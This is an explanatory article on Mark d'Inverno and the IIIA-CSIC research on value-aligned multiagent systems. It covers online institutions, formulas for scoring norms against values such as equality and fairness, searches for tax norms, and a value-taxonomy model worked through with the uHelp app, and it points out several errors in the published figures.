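# Mark d'Inverno and the IIIA-CSIC work on value-aligned multiagent systems

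## What is this research program, and what is Mark d'Inverno's part in it?

Mark d'Inverno is a computer scientist and jazz pianist who has spent much of his career on the theory of agents, which are people or programs that act on their own decisions within a shared system. He works with researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) in Barcelona, a centre of the Spanish National Research Council, on how to build software whose behaviour anyone can check against stated human values. Nobody can test a claim that software is fair until someone writes down what fairness would look like in that particular system, and the Barcelona program is largely an attempt to write such descriptions in a form that a computer can use.

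The research program has many authors and no single founding paper. D'Inverno co-wrote some of its central texts but not others.

### From agents to institutions

D'Inverno earned degrees in mathematics and computation at Oxford and joined the University of Westminster in 1992, according to a biography on a University of Colorado site. He received his doctorate from University College London in 1998 with a thesis called "Agents, Agency and Autonomy". The Hong Kong Baptist University page *Mark d'Inverno* describes his early research as symbolic AI and formal specification, which means describing a system unambiguously in mathematical notation. He wrote the book *Understanding Agent Systems* with Michael Luck, another agent researcher. Academia Europaea's list of d'Inverno's publications includes the second edition, from 2004.

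D'Inverno worked with researchers in Barcelona before the work on values began. In 2012 he, Luck, Pablo Noriega, Juan Rodríguez-Aguilar and Carles Sierra published "Communicating open systems" in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Sierra, a researcher at IIIA-CSIC, cites that paper in his 2020 keynote slides, *Responsible Autonomy*, when he explains electronic institutions. These systems stand between self-interested programs and their environment and apply the rules. Different people build the programs in different languages, and the programs come and go without anyone knowing in advance which ones will take part. In 2013 d'Inverno, Sierra and Nardine Osman, also of IIIA-CSIC, published a paper with five others on museum exhibits for several visitors at once.

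Academia Europaea's page *Mark d'Inverno* now lists him as Professor of Music and Performing Arts at Hong Kong Baptist University and adjunct professor at IIIA-CSIC. He was professor of computer science at Goldsmiths, University of London, from 2006 to 2024, and many descriptions still place him there.

### Agents, norms and values

In a multiagent system, such as an online marketplace, several agents interact. The agents can be people, programs or both. Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues wrote in a 2016 call for research, *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems*, that designers can assume little about the participants. The system has no access to how they make decisions. They have different motives and may work for different people or organizations, and some will be incompetent or ill-intentioned.

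The designer does control the norms. A norm, such as a tax or a limit on requests, is a rule that permits, forbids or changes the outcome of an action. Sierra gives the example of the irrigation communities of L'Horta, in the farmland around Valencia. On 29 May 1435, a group of 84 irrigators approved formal regulations for sharing water, some of which had already been in use for much longer. Farmers take water in turns, which makes cheating easy to notice, and Sierra puts the frequency of sanctions at only 0.8%. He also counts much smaller rules as norms, such as one person's instruction to an app to hold back messages during an afternoon nap.

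Norms specify what people may do, and the researchers use values to judge whether those norms are good. They take their idea of a value from social psychology, especially the work of Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz defines a value as a belief about desirable ends or ways of behaving that applies across situations, guides how people choose and judge actions, and is ranked against the person's other values. Two nurses may both care about a patient's comfort and independence but act differently because they rank the two differently. Schwartz asked people to rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives on a scale from −1 (a value they oppose) through 0 (unimportant) to 7 (of supreme importance).

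Psychologists disagree about what kind of thing a value is. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) compare ten definitions, which describe values variously as conceptions, beliefs, principles and convictions. Without trying to settle the disagreement, they keep the idea that most of the definitions share, that values guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable for a person or a group.

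They also decline to adopt Schwartz's list of ten universal values, or anyone else's list. They argue that new technologies bring new values, and their own fieldwork found that fire services in Costa Rica and Catalonia had quite different values. This choice seems sensible. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025), by a separate group of researchers, treats Schwartz's theory as a good starting point but warns that it may oversimplify plural values or overstate how far cultures share them. A model that borrows only the idea of values as ranked guides to behaviour avoids most of that criticism, though it still assumes that people can put their values in some kind of order.

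### What "provably aligned" means here

Nearly every paper in the program starts from a challenge posed in 2014 by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, who proposed that the field should stop aiming at pure intelligence and try to build "intelligence that is provably aligned with human values". This task became known as the value alignment problem. In this literature, value alignment is the degree to which the behaviour of an agent or system satisfies a stated set of values.

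In *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions* (2023), Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues use "provably" to mean that there is an informal but objective way of determining alignment, "not necessarily proof-theoretic". Roughly, two people who accept the same measure and look at the same record should reach the same conclusion. This is looser than the usual sense in computer science, where a proof shows that a program has some property in every case that the assumptions allow.

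Relying on measurement rather than proof is a real concession, because a measurement covers only the states that someone has observed or simulated, while a proof would also cover those that have not come up yet. But these systems include people, and nobody can prove much about what people will do. A standard based on observed results can at least apply to such systems.

The same authors then split Russell's problem into embedding chosen values in a system and assessing whether its behaviour matches them. Both tasks require the designers to say openly which values they mean.

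### An auction as an online institution

To make the two jobs manageable, Noriega and colleagues consider only online institutions, which are online multiagent systems where every interaction passes through an interface that enforces declared rules. They base the idea on ordinary institutions and use the auction as their example.

In an auction room, a raised hand is a bid only because the house rules make it one. The same is true of a click in an online auction. The software checks whether the bidder has registered, whether the sale is still open and whether her offer beats the current price. If all three hold, the price changes for everybody at once. Otherwise, the click has no effect on the auction. Bidders may come and go, and some may be programs, but the auction works regardless of how any of them think.

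The norms can be elaborate. Sierra shows one for a bidder who wins with an offer he cannot pay. The rule deducts a tenth of the item's value from the bidder's credit and requires the auctioneer to restart the bidding, with new offers above 120% of the old price.

Noriega and colleagues divide any such institution into three parts, which they label W, I and T:

- **The world (W)** is the piece of reality that matters to the activity. In an auction it holds the painting, the buyers and their money.
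- **The institution (I)** is an abstract description of that piece of reality, together with the rules of the game. It replaces each buyer with an identifier and the price with a variable. One part models what can physically happen, and another holds the artificial constraints, such as a minimum bid.
- **The technology (T)** is the hardware and software that runs those rules, with a data structure for each fact and a process for each participant.

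The three must change together. When the hammer falls, the painting has a new owner in the world, the lot counts as sold under the rules, and the database records the sale, all in one step. This requirement is called cohesiveness. A second requirement, integrity, is that only admitted agents get an interface and no one can corrupt the data. A third is compatibility with the system's surroundings: the sale must be legally valid, the payment service must work, and the system must suit the way people in that trade do business.

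### Why a finite, observable state matters

The state of an online institution at any moment is the set of facts that hold inside it. By definition, that set is finite and every fact in it is observable. The whole case for measuring alignment depends on these two properties.

Values give people preferences between states of the world. If the states consist of facts that a program can read, the people involved can say which states they prefer for each value and pick some of those as goals. For each goal, they can define a function that measures how well a state satisfies it. A second function combines these measurements into a score for the value. Noriega and colleagues use the term "Objective Stance" for the resulting view that the facts of the current state are enough to calculate how well a system is aligned with a value.

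Suppose the people who run and use an auction site value openness to newcomers, and agree that first-time buyers should win at least 30 of every 100 lots. The site stores each lot, its winner and the winner's past purchases. A program counts 24 such wins per 100 lots and reports a shortfall of six. If the owners then change the registration process, they can run the count again to see whether the figure has changed. "Finite" means that the program can check every entry, and "observable" means that nobody has to guess what an entry is.

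The arithmetic in that example is objective only once people have agreed on the goal and the threshold, and the authors openly assume that a system's owners, builders and users can reach consensus on such things. They also accept that their method commits them to a weak form of consequentialism, the view that an action's results make it right or wrong. A site could meet the target for newcomers by means that its users would dislike, and the score would reflect this only if someone had made those means part of a goal too.

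The interface also doesn't record what happens outside it. If three dealers agree over the telephone not to bid against each other, the auction's state contains no trace of the agreement. The 2016 manifesto had already discussed this difficulty, using the example of a television game show whose contestants form coalitions to vote. The designer can accept the joint vote and ignore how it came about, or bring the bargaining inside the system and regulate it. Only the second choice makes the bargaining measurable, and it may not be possible with dealers who have telephones.

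Noriega and colleagues claim that aligning an online institution involves essentially the same requirements as aligning AI in general, but they add that they have not yet explored whether their design advice carries over to other autonomous systems. That caveat should temper the claim, because designers give an online institution a finite, observable state, which a robot in a busy street may not have.

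### Value awareness and the people behind it

Osman (2025) has since widened the program's aim in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, which defines value-aware AI as a system that identifies and understands a person's values, abides by them, and explains its own behaviour and that of others in terms of them. Three research pillars follow from this definition. The first is learning values and representing them formally, the second is keeping both single agents and whole multiagent systems aligned with them, and the third is explaining behaviour by reference to them. Osman reports progress on the first two and calls research on the third underdeveloped. The software is also meant to make people more aware of values, as in projects that aim to help doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona and trainee firefighters see which values their possible actions would promote.

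Two grants, VALAWAI and VAE, link these strands. VALAWAI is a European Union project under the Horizon research programme, and VAE is funded by Spain's science ministry and the EU's NextGenerationEU recovery fund. Osman acknowledges both grants in her overview, as do Noriega, Verhagen, Padget and d'Inverno in their 2023 paper.

D'Inverno's contributions fall into two groups. He and Osman wrote the papers on representing values, which break an abstract value down into properties that a program can test. The first was a short research agenda, *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023). The full model appeared at a leading conference on agents as *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), alongside the longer *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*. He wrote the papers on online institutions, from the 2016 manifesto to the 2023 paper, with Noriega, Harko Verhagen of Stockholm University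 and Julian Padget of the University of Bath. Together they developed conscientious design, a method for building such institutions around the values of the people they affect.

D'Inverno is not an author of the program's other formal model, which scores a norm by whether it leads to states that people prefer. Sierra, Osman, Noriega, Jordi Sabater-Mir and Antoni Perelló-Moragues presented that model in 2019 and posted it online in 2021, and Osman and d'Inverno credit it to them. The program's background also lies partly in earlier work without him. Osman and Sierra (2018), in *Responsible Technologies*, complained that debate about ethical AI focused on policy, education and research culture, while no computational method was yet mature enough to help. Osman, Manel Rodríguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir wrote a 2025 paper on teaching firefighters their organisation's values, which *Learning the Value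 Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists in its references.

D'Inverno and Sierra have worked together on electronic institutions and museum software, but Osman's 2025 overview of the program lists no joint paper by them on value alignment. The link between d'Inverno's model and Sierra's is Osman, who co-wrote both.

Music now takes up most of d'Inverno's public work. His 2025 talk in Barcelona was at a workshop on creativity and improvisation with AI, and Hong Kong Baptist University lists the computational modelling of human values last among his eight research interests. He has not dropped that work, though. In February 2026 he and Osman revised the online version of their 2023 paper and gave it the title of the conference paper, *A computational framework for human values*.

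## How can a rule be scored against a value?

In the model that Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) present in *Value alignment*, norms change the outcomes of actions. Under a 20% income tax, for example, a worker keeps four-fifths of her salary on payday instead of all of it. The tax scores well on a value such as equality if it tends to lead to situations that people prefer in light of that value.

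### From preferences to a score

The model represents the world as a set of states and a set of actions. An action takes the world from one state to another in a step called a transition. A path is a chain of transitions, each starting where the previous one ended.

The model represents a value as a preference between two states. For a given agent and a given value, the function Prf(s, s′) returns a number from −1 to 1. A positive number means the agent prefers the new state s′ to the old state s, a negative number means the opposite, and 0 means the agent is indifferent. Someone who values gender equality would give a positive number to a change that raises women's pay to match men's. The number should depend only on facts that bear on the value, so a change in engineers' overall pay should not affect it. Sierra and colleagues leave the general method for turning such facts into numbers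 to later work.

A norm replaces some of the transitions with others, as the tax does on payday. The alignment of the norm with the value is the average preference over every transition on every path in the changed world:

Algn(n, v) = Σₚ Σᵢ Prf(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) ÷ Σₚ length(p)

Here n is the norm and v is the value. Each p is a path possible once the norm applies, and length(p) is the number of transitions on it. The states before and after the i-th transition are sᵢ₋₁ and sᵢ, and Prf is one agent's preference between them with respect to v. A positive result means the norm tends to lead to states this agent prefers. Subtracting one norm's score from another's shows which is better aligned, and by how much. The same calculation works for groups of people and sets of values, though the authors do not settle how a society should combine them.

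Most systems have far too many paths to list, so the authors suggest Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer picks many paths of the same length at random and averages over them.

The score measures change, so a single figure is easy to misread. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, apply almost the same formula to a car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. A rule that the car must always drive slowly keeps it safe and scores 0 for safety, because the car's state never changes. A rule that allows fast driving when the car is safe scores about −0.22. The slow rule rightly scores higher, but a rule that kept a car permanently unsafe would also score 0. The scores are therefore much more useful for comparing rules that start from the same state than for grading a rule on its own.

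### Taxing the prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues try out the model on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players, α and β, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The players repeat the game, and the state of the world is the pair (x, y) of their winnings so far. The authors compare three norms. One imposes no tax. An incremental tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. A flat tax takes a third of everything. Each round then pays α and β as follows:

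| Choices in the round | No tax | Incremental tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Only α defects | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

The paper gives four definitions of "equality". The first measures the relative gap between the players, |x − y| / max(x, y), and a new state is preferred to the extent that this gap has fallen.

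Suppose that α always cooperates, while β cooperates in five of ten rounds and defects in the rest. The final totals are (30, 75) with no tax, (15, 35) with the incremental tax and (20, 50) with the flat tax. The gaps are 0.600, 0.571 and 0.600. Both players started with equal totals, so the gap grew in every case. Dividing by the ten rounds gives scores of about −0.060, −0.057 and −0.060. The incremental tax scores slightly better than the other two, which tie. The paper reports the same ordering from 20,000 sampled games of ten rounds each.

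The advantage is larger if α always defects and β again divides its choices evenly. The gap is then 0.75 with no tax or a flat tax, but still 0.571 with the incremental tax.

Under this definition of equality, a flat tax at any rate below 100% scores the same as no tax, because it shrinks both totals in the same proportion and so leaves the relative gap unchanged. This follows from the arithmetic, though it is not in the paper.

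The route to the final state doesn't matter either. Each intermediate gap enters the sum twice, once as the gap after a round and once, with the opposite sign, as the gap before the next round. These terms cancel, leaving only the gap at the start minus the gap at the end. A game in which one player was far ahead until the last few rounds gets the same score as a close one if both finish with the same gap.

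The preferred tax also has a drawback that the equality score doesn't measure. It cuts the reward for mutual cooperation from 6 to 3, which is what the players get if they both defect. A designer who also cared about prosperity, or about cooperation itself, would need to score the tax against a second value to account for this loss.

### Other meanings of equality

The ordering of the norms depends heavily on what α means by equality. The second definition multiplies α's proportional gain in the round, (x′ − x)/x′, by one minus the new gap, so the score reflects both the gain and the gap. The third subtracts half of β's proportional gain from half of α's. This is an odd measure of equality, since it rises when α gains faster than β even if α is already ahead. Under both definitions, the paper reports that the three norms tie in most set-ups. The exception is when β always defects and α chooses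 at random, where the incremental tax comes first.

The fourth definition counts only α's own proportional gain. Under this definition, having no tax always scores at least as well as either tax, and if α always cooperates, the paper ranks no tax first, the flat tax second and the incremental tax last. When both players choose at random, the paper reports that all three options tie under every definition.

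Some of these results don't follow from the printed formulas. If α always cooperates, the flat tax cuts all of α's totals by a third and the incremental tax halves them. Neither changes α's proportional gains, so the fourth definition should produce a tie. The reported ranking would make sense if the formula used absolute gains, which for each round of mutual cooperation are 6 with no tax, 4 with the flat tax and 3 with the incremental tax.

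The tie between random players is also doubtful under the first definition. Sierra and colleagues say the tie arises because random play leads to an egalitarian society. The two players have equal winnings on average, but one usually finishes a ten-round game ahead. If play starts at (0, 0), the expected scores are roughly −0.028 with no tax and −0.023 with the incremental tax. This gap is wider than the one that puts the incremental tax first when α always cooperates. The paper gives only the orderings, without the scores or the margin that counts as a tie, so it is hard to tell where the discrepancy arose. The example explains the method well, but its results need recomputing before anyone relies on them.

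### Agents who respond to the rules

The formula gives every transition the same weight, as if all were equally likely. Sierra and colleagues say this is untrue and suggest giving less weight to unlikely paths where the probabilities are known. Norms make some states easier to reach than others, and people do not choose their actions at random. Barez and Torr keep the equal weights for simplicity, even though their car example lists probabilities for some transitions, such as 0.8 for a safe car becoming unsafe when it drives fast.

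The assumption matters a great deal in the tax example. Under all three norms, a player who thinks only of the current round earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two such players always defect and earn the same amount, so every norm scores 0 on the first definition of equality and the incremental tax loses its advantage. Two players who had learned to cooperate because it earned them 6 each rather than 3 would lose that reason under the incremental tax, which would leave them with 3 either way.

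The authors assume that norms work through incentives, but incentives cannot affect agents that act at random. The scores therefore reflect how the tax changes the players' winnings, but not how it would change their behaviour.

Montes and Sierra (2020) partly tested this in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*. They kept the game and its payoffs, left out the taxes, and varied how the players behaved over 10,000 sampled games of ten rounds. They also changed the measure of equality to one that scores each new state on its own, using the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. When both players chose at random with fixed probabilities, equality was highest when they cooperated equally often, and perfect when both always cooperated or both always defected. When α played tit-for-tat, copying β's previous move, the score stayed steady however often β cooperated, but it varied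 strongly with β's behaviour when α mostly cooperated or mostly defected.

The rules were the same throughout, so an alignment score describes a set of rules together with a particular population. Montes and Sierra build on this by defining an alignment equilibrium, in which no player can improve their own alignment by changing strategy alone. If two players randomize their moves, and one cares about personal gain while the other cares about equality, the only such equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. The first player always gains by defecting, and the second can keep the outcome equal only by defecting too.

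A more realistic option is to give the agents reasons for what they do. *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (Aguilera, Montes and colleagues, 2024) simulates residents of Barcelona who have needs such as food, shelter and friendship, which become more urgent over time. An agent scores each available action by multiplying how far it would satisfy each need by the need's urgency and by the importance of the need's category, then adding up the results. It takes the action with the highest total. Norms change the agents' circumstances. One adds 700 a month to an unemployed agent's wealth, and another fines agents for sleeping on the street. The paper reports that policies which discriminate against the poor are associated with greater inequality of wealth. These agents are more believable than agents that choose at random, but the result now depends on many numbers for needs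 and satisfactions, which the team adjusted in trial runs.

### Searching for better norms

Once a program can score a norm, it can also search for norms that score well. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) wrote norms with adjustable numbers, such as tax rates, and had a computer search for the settings that scored best. They developed the method further in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022).

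Their test system is a society of 200 agents who start with random wealth between 0 and 100. At each step the program sorts them by wealth into five groups of 40 and taxes each group at its own rate. The money goes into a fund, which grows by 5% and then pays out a set share to each group. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. Four norms govern the system: the tax rates, the shares paid out, the probability of catching an evader (at most one half) and the fine.

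Montes and Sierra change the original model by scoring only the state at the end of each path and judging it from the point of view of an outside authority, such as a tax office, instead of averaging individuals' preferences. They score equality as 1 minus twice the Gini index. They define fairness as tax evaders ending up poor, so its score rises from −1 to 1 with the proportion of evaders who finish in the poorest group.

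The search uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 100 candidate tax systems and repeatedly combines the better ones. Each candidate's score is an average over 500 simulated paths of ten steps. The table shows the resulting systems' scores on both values.

| What the search maximized | Equality | Fairness | Chance of catching an evader | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 | – | – |
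| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | 44% | 61% |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 45% | 56% |
| The two scores multiplied together | 0.71 | 0.88 | 31% | 77% |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 | 45% | 85% |

Montes and Sierra call these systems optimal, but they set the search to stop once a candidate passed 0.9, so the systems that scored 0.95 and 0.93 may not be the best available.

The system for fairness takes 72% from the second-richest group and 66% from the richest, where evaders who escape detection tend to end up, and pays the largest share of the fund to the middle group. The poorest group pays 1% and receives 2% of the fund, so evaders who fall into it stay there. So do honest taxpayers, who make up at least 30 of the group's 40 members, since there are only ten evaders. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the system impoverishes many law-abiding citizens. The definition of fairness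 did not penalize this. The system for equality has the opposite fault of letting most of the evaders become the richest people in the society.

The agents in this test also never change their behaviour. An evader facing an 85% fine tries to evade as often as one facing no fine, so the fines take money without deterring anyone. Montes and Sierra left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple, and expect the best norms to depend on how the agents decide.

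### Which norm deserves the credit?

A designer may want to know which of the four norms is doing the work. Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. For a norm n in a system of k norms, it is:

φ(n) = Σ [ |M|! (k − |M| − 1)! ÷ k! ] × [ Algn(M ∪ {n}) − Algn(M) ]

The sum covers every set M of the other norms, including the empty set, and |M| is the number of norms in M. This is equivalent to adding the norms in every possible order and averaging how much the score changes when n is added. Leaving a norm out means setting its numbers to a baseline under which nothing in the society changes, with no tax, no detection, no fine, and equal shares for each group.

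For equality, the tax rates contribute 0.50 of the total improvement of 0.61, and the other three norms contribute almost nothing. For fairness, the shares paid out (0.45), detection (0.46) and fines (0.42) contribute about equally, while the tax rates contribute only 0.19.

When the search multiplied the two scores together, the tax rates got 0.00, because they help in some combinations of norms and do harm in others, and the two effects cancel. Montes and Sierra prove that a zero shows a norm to be irrelevant only if adding norms never lowers the score. This system doesn't meet that condition, so the zero doesn't show that the society could do without the tax rates.

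Montes and Sierra also measure how compatible two values are. Values are compatible to degree d under a set of norms if the norms score at least d on each of them. The system for equality scores −0.28 on fairness, which makes the two values incompatible, but the system for fairness still scores 0.60 on equality. Searching directly for the greatest compatibility gives 0.74 on both. Multiplying the scores had already achieved 0.71, and they concede that the direct search adds little.

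### When a good average hides a bad moment

Judging a system by its final state or its average can conceal serious harm along the way. Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, illustrate this with a drought in which a tanker carries water from a reservoir to four villages with between 25 and 1,050 inhabitants. A delivery plan might be fair on average and still leave one village without enough water for basic needs at some point, and no decision-maker should accept such a plan. They observe that Montes and Sierra did not examine in detail whether the paths behind a good score were acceptable.

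They address this by adding limits that apply at every step. One requires every state on the path to score above a fixed threshold. Another allows an action only if its immediate result is nearly as good as the best available result. The program then looks for the plan with the best average among the plans that meet the limits. This seems a clear improvement for values such as safety or subsistence, where later gains cannot make up for an earlier disaster. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and defines alignment as a preference between whole sequences of events, so the order and timing of events can count.

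### Judging the action instead of the outcome

All these methods need a simulation of what happens under a norm. An alternative is to ask what people think of the action the norm regulates. The program in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) chose norms partly by how strongly they supported certain values, but someone had to supply that support as an input. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate the support in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023).

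For each value, they give an action two numbers between −1 and 1. One measures how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and the other how praiseworthy it is not to. An obligation to perform the action promotes the value by half the difference between the two. A prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign, and a permission gets the obligation's number multiplied by a fraction that the decision-maker chooses. They score a norm overall by multiplying its promotion of each value by that value's importance and adding up the results.

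Their running example is about litter. Clearing rubbish from one's path scores 0.8 for civility and leaving it scores 0, so an obligation to clear it promotes civility by 0.4. Clearing it takes time, so the obligation promotes timeliness by −0.5. Civility counts double, so the total is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clear all the rubbish in sight scores 0, and permission to kick rubbish aside scores −1. A standard optimization program then picks the highest-scoring set of norms in which no norms conflict with or duplicate each other.

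Serramia and colleagues also applied the method to the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey of public attitudes. They weighted two values, religion and permissiveness, by the proportions of religious and non-religious respondents. They took each group's answers about adoption by homosexual couples and about divorce as its judgement of those practices. Permitting adoption scored 0.56 in Sweden, 0.07 in the Czech Republic and −0.62 in Albania. The program recommended permitting both practices in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

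The Czech figure is close to zero, but the program treats it as no less decisive than the Swedish one. The inputs are also rough. The judgement of adoption comes from a survey question about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. The survey did not ask about refraining from either action, so the researchers assumed that refraining had the reverse of the action's score. They present the exercise as an illustration, which is the best way to read it.

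The method needs much less computation than simulation and its reasoning is easy to follow, but it cannot reveal that a popular rule has bad effects. A tax that people approve of scores well even if it removes the reason to cooperate. The method also chooses from a list of ready-made norms, whereas Montes and Sierra's search can set a tax rate.

The two groups disagree about what kind of ethics is involved. Montes and Sierra describe the earlier work of Serramia and colleagues as implicitly deontological, meaning that it ties norms to values directly instead of through the norms' results. Serramia and colleagues call their own 2023 method "inherently utilitarian" and list this among its limitations.

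## How does an abstract value become something a program can check?

Before Montes and Sierra's computer could search for a fair tax system, they had to decide that fairness meant tax evaders ending up poor. Serramia and colleagues had to supply numbers for how praiseworthy it is to clear litter. Both methods require someone to decide beforehand what the value means. Osman and d'Inverno wanted to include that step in the model. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, they object that earlier work defined values either as labels, such as the word "fairness", or as goals. They propose a structure that also records what a value means, how important it is and how it relates to other values.

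*On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) had already made a similar complaint, observing that most research treated values as abstract entities, usually with some order of preference, and paid little attention to the values themselves. This is a little harsh on Sierra and colleagues, who gave four quite precise definitions of equality in the prisoner's dilemma. But nothing connected the four formulas or showed which one suited which situation.

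### A graph that runs from labels to tests

Osman and d'Inverno represent a value as a value taxonomy, V = (N, E, I), which has three parts:

- **Nodes (N).** A label node holds the name of an abstract idea, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". A property node holds a condition that a program can test, such as whether a member of a group has offered help more often than she has asked for it.
- **Links (E).** Each link runs from a more general node, the parent, to a more specific one, the child.
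- **Importance (I).** This function gives each node a number, or leaves it undefined. The examples use a scale from −1 (opposition) through 0 (indifference) to 1 (utmost importance).

The links never form a loop, but a node can have several parents. "Equal treatment", for example, is a narrower version of both "equality" and "social justice". Property nodes can appear only at the bottom. Putting one above another would require a program to check that the upper condition covers every case of the lower one, which is left for future work.

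Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that a program needs only the property nodes to judge behaviour. The labels let people in a community see that two tests are competing interpretations of the same idea, argue about which one they meant, and add a third if neither fits.

The links capture only one kind of relation, though. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. A single utility number for each outcome doesn't record that reason. A value taxonomy wouldn't record it either, since vaccination is a means to health and not a more specific kind of health. The links also don't show which values tend to conflict.

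### Why a parent's importance is an average

If a community cares little about everything it counts as fairness, it can hardly care a great deal about fairness. Osman and d'Inverno therefore require a parent's importance to be a combination of its children's, which they call coherence. They set three conditions for the function A that does the combining:

- The order of the children makes no difference.
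- If all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too.
- Raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

Suppose the least important child has 0.2 and the most important has 0.8. If every child had 0.2, the parent would have 0.2 as well. Raising the children to their actual levels cannot lower that figure, so the parent must have at least 0.2. The same reasoning from the other end shows that it has at most 0.8. For any set of importances λ:

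min λ = A(min λ, …, min λ) ≤ A(λ) ≤ A(max λ, …, max λ) = max λ

Mathematicians call a function that meets all three conditions an averaging operator. Osman and d'Inverno use the ordinary mean in their examples, but taking the median or the lowest number would also qualify. They leave the choice to whoever builds the system.

People will rarely give a number for every node, so a program fills in the rest. If a parent has an importance of 0.6 and one of its two children has 0.8, the other child must have 0.4. If the numbers that people supply contradict each other, the program reports an error and stops.

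### What fairness meant to two communities

The main example is uHelp, an app that finds volunteers within a person's social network for everyday tasks, such as covering a shift at work or lending chairs for a party. A team at IIIA-CSIC that included Osman developed it. Fairness came up as an important value in design meetings with potential users.

The first community, a group of single mothers, took fairness to mean balanced give and take, because they wanted to keep out members who would always ask for help and never offer it. The researchers later discussed the app with a community that supports older people. That definition did not work there, because the older members were meant to do most of the asking and the volunteers most of the giving. Fairness instead meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

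The taxonomy now includes both readings, with fairness split into reciprocity and fair treatment. Reciprocity leads down to balanced give and take, while fair treatment leads down to a balanced division of labour and to fitting reward, the idea that harder tasks deserve more. Fitting reward has no property node yet, so a program cannot test it.

Balanced give and take has two property nodes. One compares the number of times a member asks for help with the number of times the app's users chose her to help, and the other compares it with the number of times she offered. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community that at first counts only the times a member was chosen, so the app stops people who volunteer repeatedly but are never picked from asking for help. Counting their offers solves this. The test for an even division of labour checks that the actual spread of tasks among volunteers differs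 from a perfectly equal one by less than a threshold.

To adapt the taxonomy to a new context, a community keeps all the nodes and links and changes only the importances. A zero switches a property off. The single mothers, in the example, later decide that they like the test for dividing work evenly and adopt it alongside their own:

| Property | Older people's community | Single mothers, after revision |
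|---|---|---|
| Requests in proportion to offers of help | 0 | 0.8 |
| Requests in proportion to times chosen to help | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks spread evenly among volunteers | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI*, Osman and d'Inverno (2023) had earlier given both give-and-take properties an importance of −0.5 rather than zero in the older people's community, reasoning that they were "not only irrelevant in this context, but not wanted". Zero seems better, because with a negative number the community would count as less fair if an older member managed to give as much help as she received.

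Importance values of zero complicate the averages. In the older people's community, reciprocity has an importance of 0 and fair treatment has 0.9, so the mean for fairness is 0.45. Osman and d'Inverno give it 0.9 instead, which works only if the program removes the unused branch before it averages. Their figure is sensible, because a community can reject one reading of fairness without caring less about fairness overall. But their definition keeps the unused nodes in the taxonomy, so the result depends on the order of the steps.

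### Scoring a community's behaviour

The alignment of an entity e, such as a community, with a taxonomy in context c is:

A(e, V_c) = Σₚ I_c(p) × sd(e, p) ÷ |N_φ,c|

Here p is a property node, I_c(p) is its importance in that context, sd(e, p) is the degree to which e's behaviour satisfies p, and |N_φ,c| is the number of property nodes. A system that stays fair throughout can score highly on this measure, which it cannot do on Sierra and colleagues' path-based score.

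Suppose a community's incentives to volunteer work moderately well and its strict rules for sharing out tasks work very well. It satisfies the give-and-take property to degree 0.5 and the even-division property to degree 0.9. These properties have importances of 1 and 0.5, respectively, so the score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = (0.5 + 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.475. Osman and d'Inverno made these figures up rather than measuring them among uHelp's users.

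They do not check what the community would score if it satisfied both properties completely. It would score only (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties and not by their total importance. This makes the result hard to interpret. A second community that gave both properties an importance of 0.2 and satisfied them completely would score 0.2. It would look much less fair than the first community, which scored 0.475, even though it had done everything it set out to do. So scores from different communities are not directly comparable. This is not a problem when one community compares several options using the same taxonomy and importances, because the divisor is then the same each time.

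The unused property causes a related problem because the single mothers' taxonomy still contains its node, for times chosen to help, with an importance of 0. Counting that node would make the divisor 3 and the score 0.317. Dividing by total importance would fix both faults, at least when no importance is negative. The example would then score 0.95 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.63. Perfect satisfaction would score 1, and unused properties would not affect the score.

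### A property that rewards the wrong people

A second check concerns the give-and-take property itself. The single mothers wanted to discourage members who take more than they give, but the printed condition is:

requests ÷ offers > 1

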